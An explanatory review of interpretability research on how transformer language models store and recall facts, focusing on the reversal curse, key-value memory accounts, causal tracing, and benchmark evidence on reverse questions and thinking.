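# Reverse Lookup of Facts in Language Models and Whether Representation Similarity Explains Recall Errors

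## What a factual lookup is inside a language model

Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. This fact has a subject (Oasis), a relation (played its first gig at) and an object (the Boardwalk), and a user can ask a language model for it in either direction. "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" requires a forward lookup, in which the model recalls the object from the subject. Most texts give the fact in this order. "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" requires a reverse lookup, in which the model recalls the subject from the object. Models often succeed at the forward lookup of a fact but fail at the reverse lookup. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

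According to the similarity hypothesis, a language model gives some wrong or repeated answers because the vector that encodes the question is close to the vector of a wrong item. This item may be an answer the model has already tried or an unrelated item whose vector happens to be similar.

According to the hypothesis, similar vectors exist near the query, occur where the model errs, and cause the error. Similar vectors are easy to find in any large model, and finding them is little evidence that they cause errors. Testing whether they do requires knowing which vectors the model compares with each other and at what point.

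### From text to the next token

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that usually has a thousand entries or more, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a series of additions. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

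new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. A position can receive information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. In the prompt "Oasis played its first gig at", the vector at "Oasis" may come to hold stored facts about the band, but it cannot reflect which fact is needed to complete the prompt. The model can process the relation, "played its first gig at", only at later positions.

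After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at the final position with each row of the unembedding matrix, which has one fixed row for each token in the vocabulary. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The result for each token is its raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

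An example with two-entry vectors shows how this works. Let the final vector be q = (3, 4), and let two tokens have the vectors a = (4, 3) and b = (10, 0). The dot product of q and a is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and the dot product of q and b is 3×10 + 4×0 = 30, so b scores higher even though a is closer to q in both distance and angle. If these were the only tokens, softmax would give b more than 99% of the probability, because a gap of six between logits means a probability ratio of about 400 to 1.

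Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors q and a both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The vector b has length 10, so its cosine with q is 30/50 = 0.6. By cosine, a is closer to q, but the model outputs b because b has the larger dot product with q (30 versus 24). Many studies of similarity report cosines, but the model ranks tokens by dot product, and the two rankings can differ.

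### Three meanings of "key"

Researchers borrow the terms "query" and "key" from information retrieval, where a system matches a query against stored keys and returns the content associated with the best match. In a transformer, these terms apply in three places, and the vectors are different in each.

| Key | Where it comes from | Query it meets | Effect of a good match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention key | The model computes one per token position, afresh for every prompt | A vector computed from the position that is reading | The reading position takes in more of what the matched position holds |
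| MLP key | A row of the layer's first weight matrix, fixed after training | The residual stream vector that enters the layer | The layer adds more of the value vector paired with that key |
| Vocabulary key | A row of the unembedding matrix, fixed after training | The final vector at the last position | The token's logit rises |

Peng, An and Shang (2024) stated the similarity hypothesis for vocabulary keys in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*. These keys stay fixed while the query changes with the context. The difference between two tokens' logits is the dot product of the query with the difference between their keys. If the keys are nearly the same, the logits are close for almost any query, so a question that raises one token's logit also raises the other's. The paper's example is the pair "P" and "Q", whose keys are similar because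 both are capital letters, regardless of the words they begin.

A winning token has a large dot product with the query by definition, so finding the query near a wrong winner's key only restates the error in geometric terms. The similarity hypothesis becomes informative when the keys are similar to each other, independently of the question, or when similarity earlier in the computation moves the final query to the wrong place.

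Crowding among vocabulary keys is not evidence of crowding among attention keys or MLP keys, and the mechanics give some reason for caution about extending the hypothesis to them. Two positions with similar attention keys in one prompt may have quite different keys in the next. MLP keys are fixed, but each match score passes through a nonlinear function before it affects the output. ReLU, a common choice, sets every negative score to zero. Attention weights and token probabilities each sum to one, so a similar competitor reduces the share of the correct entry. MLP layers have no softmax, so their matches add up instead of competing for a fixed total.

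### Storage as key and value

The idea that MLP layers hold a model's knowledge comes in large part from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). They observed that the formula for an MLP layer is almost the formula for a lookup table. The layer takes the dot product of its input with each key, passes the result through the nonlinear function, and uses it as the weight on the matching value. It outputs the weighted sum of all the values.

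To see what the keys respond to, the researchers took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer, sampled ten keys per layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns among the passages and found at least one for every key. Most patterns in the lower layers were superficial, such as passages ending in the same word, while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows.

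The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the next word in the passage that most activated its key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but the rate rose to 3.5% in higher layers, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys in a layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in it. "Lookup" is therefore a loose term, because the layer blends many entries instead of fetching one.

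*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) defines an MLP key differently. It treats only the MLP layer's second weight matrix as the memory. The key is the pattern of activity inside the layer, after the nonlinear function, when the model reads the subject's last token. This key belongs to a subject such as Oasis, whereas Geva and colleagues' key belongs to one neuron.

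The mathematics is that of a linear associative memory, which dates from the early 1970s. To store pairs of keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, add up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

An outer product vkᵀ is a matrix that returns v, scaled by the match with k, for whatever vector one multiplies it by. Multiplying W by a query q therefore gives

Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

A lookup returns the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query q. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, then setting q = k₁ makes the first dot product 1 and all the others 0, so the result is exactly v₁. For example, if k₁ = (1, 0) has the value (2, 5) and k₂ = (0, 1) has the value (7, 1), the matrix W has the rows (2, 7) and (5, 1), and multiplying it by k₁ returns (2, 5). Kowshik and Feucht (2024) note in *Factual Association*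 that a matrix can hold more pairs than it has dimensions if the keys are allowed to overlap, but this introduces some error. That error is interference, the unwanted contribution of one entry to the lookup of another.

Multiplying W by a key gives the value, but getting the key back from the value would require multiplying by the transpose of W, the same table with rows and columns swapped. A transformer does not do this when it answers a question. On this model of storage, an entry filed under Oasis therefore does not directly help a lookup that starts from the Boardwalk.

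### The standard account of forward recall

Between 2020 and 2023 these ideas grew into a three-step account of how a model completes a prompt like "Oasis played its first gig at". First, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention at the last position extracts from the subject's vector the one attribute that fits the relation.

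Meng and colleagues found evidence for the enrichment step using a method they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about a thousand factual prompts, then again with random noise added to the subject. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they kept the noise in place and restored one internal component at a time to its original state, measuring how much of the lost probability returned. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

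Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the remaining steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which carry the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45%. This second effect occurred at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

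They then examined what the subject's vector contains by the time attention reads it. When they projected the vector onto the vocabulary, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that Wikipedia passages use about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, these included "NFL" and "football". Switching off the early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The vector also contained the right answer, but at a low rank. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, it had ranked around thousandth in the subject's vector and ranked first in the attention output. Attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, and MLP layers did so for 31.3%.

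Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their account describes successful lookups. It leaves open how a lookup fails and at which step. This gap matters a good deal for the similarity hypothesis, which is meant to explain recall errors.

Later work describes the same components but a less strict order of steps. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied mainly Pythia-2.8b and found that the model reaches the correct answer by adding several contributions, many of them too weak to produce it alone. Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) read from the subject and promote its attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, they promote "basketball" even in "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read the relation and promote a whole category, such as many countries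 at once, almost regardless of the subject. MLP layers also promote the category. Even a successful lookup therefore promotes wrong answers of the right kind. When a model names the wrong country, the cause may be a weak contribution from the subject rather than confusion between two similar entries.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a route in which less of the lookup happens at the subject's position. When GPT-2 small is asked for the capital of France, two attention heads carry "France" to the last position, where a late MLP layer pushes the residual stream toward the vocabulary key of "Paris". One of the two heads can also map countries to capitals on its own, so the roles of the heads and the MLP layer overlap even in this small model.

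Where facts are located also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models. GPT models and most LLaMA models fitted the early-MLP account. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers mattered more. But the methods did not fully agree. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention had a large effect, yet cutting out the attention layer where that effect was most concentrated reduced it by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. Zeroing the outputs altogether again suggested that attention mattered more. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention's ability to route information around a single blocked layer. This is plausible, but it means that where a fact appears to be located depends partly on the method used to find it.

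Editing raises a similar doubt, because a successful edit shows that a layer can change the answer but not that the model stored the original fact there. Meng and colleagues inserted a new fact by adding one outer product to a single middle MLP layer, and the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test. Kowshik and Feucht report a reply by Hase and colleagues, who found that edits also succeed in layers other than those that causal tracing picks out.

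### Correlation and intervention

Three methods recur in the evidence on similarity, and they support conclusions of different strength.

Representational similarity analysis arose in neuroscience. Researchers present a set of stimuli, record the response to each, and tabulate the distance between every pair of responses, and they can then correlate this table with another (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) applies the method to next-token prediction, correlating a model's table with one built from the known meanings of the inputs. For factual recall, one could tabulate the cosine similarities between a model's representations of fifty questions and correlate them with a table of which questions the model mixes up. A high correlation would show that the model tends to mix up questions it represents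 similarly.

It would not show that the model computes its answers from that similarity, because the features that account for most of the variation in a model's internal vectors may not be the ones that determine its output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It learned both perfectly, but the simple feature accounted for over half of the variation in its internal vectors and the complex one for about 5%. In a similarity analysis, the network looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) includes a starker case. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that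 computed only simple features.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property. If a probe tested on facts held out from its training could recover "Oasis" from the vector at "the Boardwalk", that vector would contain the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that the model might still not use it. The paper reviews experiments that altered or removed what a probe had found and then checked the model's behaviour. One concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, and another found that they do not always do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, partly because probes can pick up accidental correlations in vectors with so many dimensions.

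*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an intervention that replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. For example, researchers can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, overwritten by the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. Patching from a working run into a failing one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the answer depends on it. Causal tracing and attention blocking are similar interventions, so the account of forward recall has stronger support than observed patterns alone would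 give it.

A patching result holds only for the prompts tested and the difference between them. An important component can also look unimportant because others take over its role when it fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that an intervention may identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

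Swapping the whole query vector for another can't show on its own that similarity caused a recall error, because the swap changes everything else the vector encodes along with its closeness to the wrong answer's key. If the error disappears, any of those changes could be the reason. A convincing test would move the query relative to that one key, or move the key itself, while keeping the rest of the question's content the same. It would also compare the effect with that of an equally large change in another direction.

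## How well models answer a question in the reverse direction

In 2023 the best language models often failed to reverse facts they recalled easily in the forward direction. Newer models answer most reverse questions about facts from Wikipedia, but still do worse on them than on forward questions. Interpreting this gap requires knowing the order in which the training texts stated the facts, and researchers can be sure of that order only when they write the texts themselves.

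### Facts that a model has read in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and studied it with invented facts. They used GPT-4 to generate fictitious celebrities and descriptions, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these facts, that is, trained the finished models further on a small set of new texts. The texts put the name before the description for 30 of the celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. Texts about a third group gave the facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts can be stated in either order.

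The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, learned the facts but could not reverse them. When trained on descriptions followed by names, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time and the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. When trained on names followed by descriptions, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and never gave the right name. The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Changing the model's size, enlarging the dataset and switching to Llama models did not help. Models easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling the fact from training rather than in the logic.

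A model could score zero even if it ranked the correct name just behind a wrong one. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues gave each model a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training texts. They found no detectable difference at any model size. This result counts against the similarity hypothesis for these facts, because if the models had only ranked a similar wrong name above the correct one, the correct name should still have been more likely than a random one.

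The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When asked to name the child from the parent, it answered correctly for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

The 79% and 33% are not directly comparable. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 got right in the forward direction, and it counts a pair as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. (Elsewhere the paper gives 28%.) For those pairs, the gap was therefore wider than the two percentages suggest. The cause is less certain than in the experiment with invented people, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Texts that introduce a celebrity's mother first are probably rare. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid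 revealing information about individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

Thirty facts and a short round of fine-tuning might be too little to teach a model to reverse facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this doubt by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with a name, followed by six attributes, including birth date, university and employer. The training data also included reverse questions with their answers for half of the people, and the test used the other half.

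Accuracy on reverse questions was close to zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name, and even when the model had read five differently worded biographies of each person with the full name in every sentence. Models trained on similarly varied biographies answered forward questions with more than 96% accuracy, so they had stored the facts. Larger models and 50 times as much data did not change the result. Accuracy rose only when the biographies put some attributes before the name, in which case a question that starts from those attributes follows the order of the training text.

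Allen-Zhu and Li found the same asymmetry in GPT-4's memory of well-known books. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. Both lookups run forward because Bible texts on the internet often print verse numbers both before and after the verses.

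They attribute the failure to left-to-right training, in which a model learns to predict each word only from the words before it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because recent analyses cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found reversal failures in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Left-to-right training also does not make the failure inevitable. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing the mix of its fine-tuning data.

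### Encoded facts and known facts

A commercial model is trained on many facts in both orders, so its failures are harder to interpret. It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate these cases, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Each model gave eight responses to every question, for a total of about 4.5 million.

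Another language model graded the responses. The grade of a question is the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones:

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The score g excludes partial answers and non-answers. For example, three correct responses, one incorrect response and four non-answers give g = 3/4 = 0.75. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5.

The subject of a fact, in WikiProfile, is whichever of its two entities comes first in the Wikipedia text. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the bassist, and a reverse question asks for the band. Calderon and colleagues use these questions to define two terms:

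- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that start with the Wikipedia text up to the object. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a direct question about the missing object. Thinking is off in both.
- A model **knows** a fact if it passes all four questions that leave out the Wikipedia passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each direction has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.

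The first definition is lenient and the second strict, so the method itself produces some gap between the two scores, but the gap is still large. GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts but knew only 61.8% without thinking, and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98.1% and knew 72.4%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts encoded rose from 14% to 76%, and the share encoded but not known even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

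Question direction accounts for part of the difference in recall. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. All 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. The larger models failed only in reverse on 40 to 50% of the facts they did not know, and failed in both directions on another 15 to 30%.

GPT-5's 74% is consistent with the near-zero scores on invented people. A WikiProfile question is "reverse" only relative to the order in which one Wikipedia page gives the fact, and other texts probably give many of the same facts the other way round. GPT-5 may have learned to name Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk by reading sentences that mention the club first. The score measures how often the model can answer reverse questions about real facts, but it does not show that the model can reverse a fact it has read in only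 one order.

Some reverse questions also include an extra clue. Several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* names its director, Paola Cortellesi, and a model could find the film through her without using the festival. However, looking only at encoded facts favours the direct questions, because the encoding tasks ask for the same answers as they do. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included all facts, and again when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

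How well known a fact is can matter more than its direction. Of the facts it encoded, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of those from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. This 21-point gap is more than twice GPT-5's gap between directions. The two factors overlap in the celebrity test, where every reverse question started from a parent, who was often far less famous than the child. The 33% result may therefore reflect obscurity as well as direction.

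Stronger models have come out since these tests, so GPT-5's nine-point gap may be out of date. Papers from later in 2026 do not seem to report separate direct and reverse scores for the newer models.

### What multiple-choice questions can show

When Calderon and colleagues made each question multiple-choice, with four options, the models no longer did worse on reverse questions. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it.

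The result does not establish this, because a model could pick the right option by forward lookup. Suppose a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and lists Oasis among four bands. A model that has stored only the forward fact can recall where each band first played and choose the one that matches, without ever having to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis. This objection has not been shown by experiment, but the standard account of recall suggests how a model could do this without writing out any steps. Early MLP layers could add stored facts at all four names at once, and the last position could then pick the band whose facts match the question.

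An earlier experiment fits the objection well. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. Each model learned about some of the celebrities from texts that put the name first and about the others from texts that put the description first. They then asked the models for the name that matched a description, first as an open question and then with four names to choose from, where guessing would score 25%.

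| Order in the training texts | Open question | Four names to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

(The open scores measure how many words of the correct answer the response contained.) The second row is more surprising. The models could usually produce these people's names from their descriptions, yet they did little better than guessing when choosing the right name from a list. If they had chosen by using the association from description to name, they should have done very well. Success at choosing from a list was instead associated with the ability to recall a description from a name, which the models had learned only for the people in the first row.

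Lin and colleagues explain this as a bias toward starting from the names in a question and recalling facts about them. When the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually wrote a sentence with a name as its subject, and did so more than 90% of the time for real celebrities. One model had learned from its training texts that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work, and chose him. It had apparently started from Pendleton's name, failed to recall his description, and used the one in the question instead.

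Extending the training from 3 to 20 passes through the texts left accuracy near chance, and practice questions helped only with the people who appeared in them. A separate analysis of attention in two Llama 2 models found that names influenced the answer more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers.

Lin and colleagues take the first row as evidence that models understand the identity between a person and a description. Forward checking is a simpler explanation, because it accounts for both rows. It may not fully apply to the models in WikiProfile, which are mostly much larger and were trained on many facts in both orders. Still, it makes recognition weak evidence of an association from object to subject.

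Multiple-choice questions can also help a model rule out options. For example, the reverse question about Love and Money mentions "former members of Friends Again", and Friends Again is one of the four options, so a model can discard that option without knowing anything about either band.

The WikiProfile data could help separate the explanations. One could take the facts for which a model fails the direct questions and measure how often it picks the right option in reverse. Its accuracy should drop sharply on these facts if it relies on forward checking, and drop less if it has a separate reverse association. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another approach, which gives away less of the answer. The test supplies only the first token of the answer and compares it with wrong first tokens of the same answer type and prior probability. The model has to produce the rest itself, so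 it has no complete candidates to check.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether facts were "encoded" only in the direct direction, because the Wikipedia text before a reverse question often contains the answer. When a model encodes a fact but fails only the reverse questions, it has clearly learned the forward association. It may have learned the reverse association but have trouble retrieving it, or it may never have learned it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines whether models that answer in both directions store one entry or two.

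### What thinking recovers

Models can recall some of these facts when they think before answering. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall without it, and less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. For GPT-5, thinking raised scores by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap between directions from 9 points to 2.

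Thinking helps more in the reverse direction mostly because models fail more often there without it. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed on 17.1% of encoded facts in the direct direction and 26% in reverse. Thinking recovered a similar share of these failures in both directions, about 70% of the direct ones and 73% of the reverse ones. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they leave out facts that a model got right without thinking but wrong with it.

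Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the gains. Thinking might make responses more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands. Or it might help the model recall a stored fact. Luck would produce an occasional right answer among the eight responses, but the models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently. The Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent, so luck may explain more of their gains.

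The researchers favour the third explanation, mainly because thinking helped much more with encoded facts and because a single stored fact is enough to answer each question. They acknowledge that this does not rule out reasoning from other facts, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work out the answer.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how thinking helps models answer factual questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, on 2,000 questions from two benchmarks. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the experiments on mechanisms and found two effects.

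The first does not depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the benefit came at least partly from the computation that the extra tokens allow. On SimpleQA-Verified, results declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

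The second effect, which they call factual priming, does depend on the content of the thinking. They collected the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model then recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was correct. It did considerably worse with filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model gave a wrong name. It named the right king when the prompt included the facts about the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when filler replaced those facts.

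Priming can also mislead a model when the facts it recalls are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, but only 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between responses to the same question.

### Whether thinking works by checking candidates

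A model that can recognise the right answer by forward lookup might answer an open reverse question by proposing candidates and checking each one that way. Gekhman and colleagues observe that the thinking in their experiments often lists candidate answers. But they did not test reverse questions separately, and their filler experiment shows that writing out candidates is not always necessary. With ordinary thinking, single answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly more often than with filler. Filler contains no candidates, so much of the gain on single answers must come from something else. Ordinary thinking had a clearer advantage over filler across repeated attempts, where listing candidates may play a larger part.

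Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested the idea on facts that the model could not have read in reverse. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 120 of the invented celebrities. The texts about 60 of them always gave the name before the description. They also trained the model to produce names from the list without any description, so that it could later propose them as answers. They then trained it to reason about reverse questions, first with sample solutions that proposed and checked candidates, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This training covered 30 of the 60 people, and the test covered the other 30.

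The model failed completely without thinking, even with 16 attempts at each question, but did clearly better than chance with thinking. One question it answered correctly described a free diver who swam with the Kraken. The model recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and rejected her, then recalled and rejected a hoverboard racer, a novelist, an astronaut and others. It never had to reverse a fact, because each check went from name to description, the same order as in the training texts.

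The method was still unreliable. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, and the model did much better when the prompt contained all the training texts. The model could reject the right person because it recalled a description incorrectly, and it could not check a name it had not proposed. In the example, it also returned to the novelist after rejecting him, which took extra time but did no other harm.

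This experiment shows that a model can learn to answer reverse questions by forward checking. It does not show that GPT-5 or Gemini 3 does so on WikiProfile, because Chaudhry and colleagues taught their model to do this. Other models may not use forward checking even where it would help. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models do not reason in the way that best helps recall unless they are explicitly told to think step by step or are trained further.

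A pool of 120 names is also small enough to search almost one by one. There are thousands of bands, so to find Oasis from its first gig this way, a model would first have to narrow the field, perhaps to bands from Manchester. Forward checking can then correct a wrong first guess, but only if the model later proposes Oasis.

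## Whether a fact and its reverse share a representation

A model that can name both the club where Oasis first played and the band that first played at the Boardwalk may have learned one association that it can use in both directions, or two separate ones. Which it learned affects how many recall errors representation similarity could explain. If each direction needs its own association and training never created the reverse one, a reverse lookup can fail even when there is no similar wrong answer near the query. If one association serves both directions, a failed reverse lookup means that the model has the information but the query doesn't retrieve it.

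### The lookup-table argument

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2023 that the reversal curse is unsurprising. On his account, a transformer stores the name of Tom Cruise's mother as a one-way lookup from his name to hers. An early attention head copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". An MLP neuron then responds to the combination and promotes "Mary" as the next token, with "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" marked for the tokens after it. The model recognises "Tom Cruise" in early layers, using the input weights of MLP neurons, but produces the name mostly in late layers, using their output weights. Training on the fact in one direction therefore adjusts different parameters from the ones needed for the other direction.

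The formula for a linear associative memory leads to the same conclusion. Let k₁ be the key for Oasis and v₁ the value for the Boardwalk. A lookup that starts from the Boardwalk by feeding v₁ back in as the query gives

Wv₁ = v₁(k₁·v₁) + v₂(k₂·v₁) + … + vₙ(kₙ·v₁)

The lookup cannot return the key k₁, because k₁ appears only inside a dot product. If v₁ is perpendicular to every key, the result is zero. If v₁ resembles the key for facts about the Boardwalk, the result is one of those facts, such as that the club was in Manchester. The lookup returns Oasis only if the matrix also holds an entry with the Boardwalk as its key and Oasis as its value.

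In the earlier example with two entries, k₁ = (1, 0) had the value v₁ = (2, 5) and k₂ = (0, 1) had the value v₂ = (7, 1). Multiplying W by v₁ gives 2v₁ + 5v₂ = (39, 15), in which the unrelated value v₂ has a larger coefficient than v₁. Multiplying the transpose of W by v₁ would give 29k₁ + 19k₂, in which the correct key k₁ has the larger coefficient, but a transformer does not apply the transpose.

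In the discussion, another commenter suggested training on reversed text. Nanda agreed that this should work but thought it avoided the puzzle, because the reversed text teaches the second entry directly. He also wrote that he could not see a reasonable way for a transformer to implement the symmetry.

### What a training step changes

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) formalised this intuition in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. They analysed gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, in a bilinear model and a one-layer transformer. In both, strengthening the weights from A to B does not necessarily strengthen those from B to A.

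To see why, imagine a table with one column for each token the model reads and one row for each token it could output. Each cell holds the amount by which reading the column's token raises the logit of the row's token. Suppose that "Oasis" and "Boardwalk" are single tokens and the model trains on the sequence "Oasis Boardwalk". The training step raises the Boardwalk cell in the Oasis column and lowers the other cells in that column. It does not change the Boardwalk column, because the model has not yet read "Boardwalk" when it makes the prediction.

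*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) works out this two-token case. If both columns start at zero, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 as training continues, while the probability of the reverse answer stays exactly that of a random guess. Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3, where the correct name was no more likely than a random one. In this derivation, reverse recall fails because the model has learned nothing that favours the correct answer, not because a similar answer competes with it.

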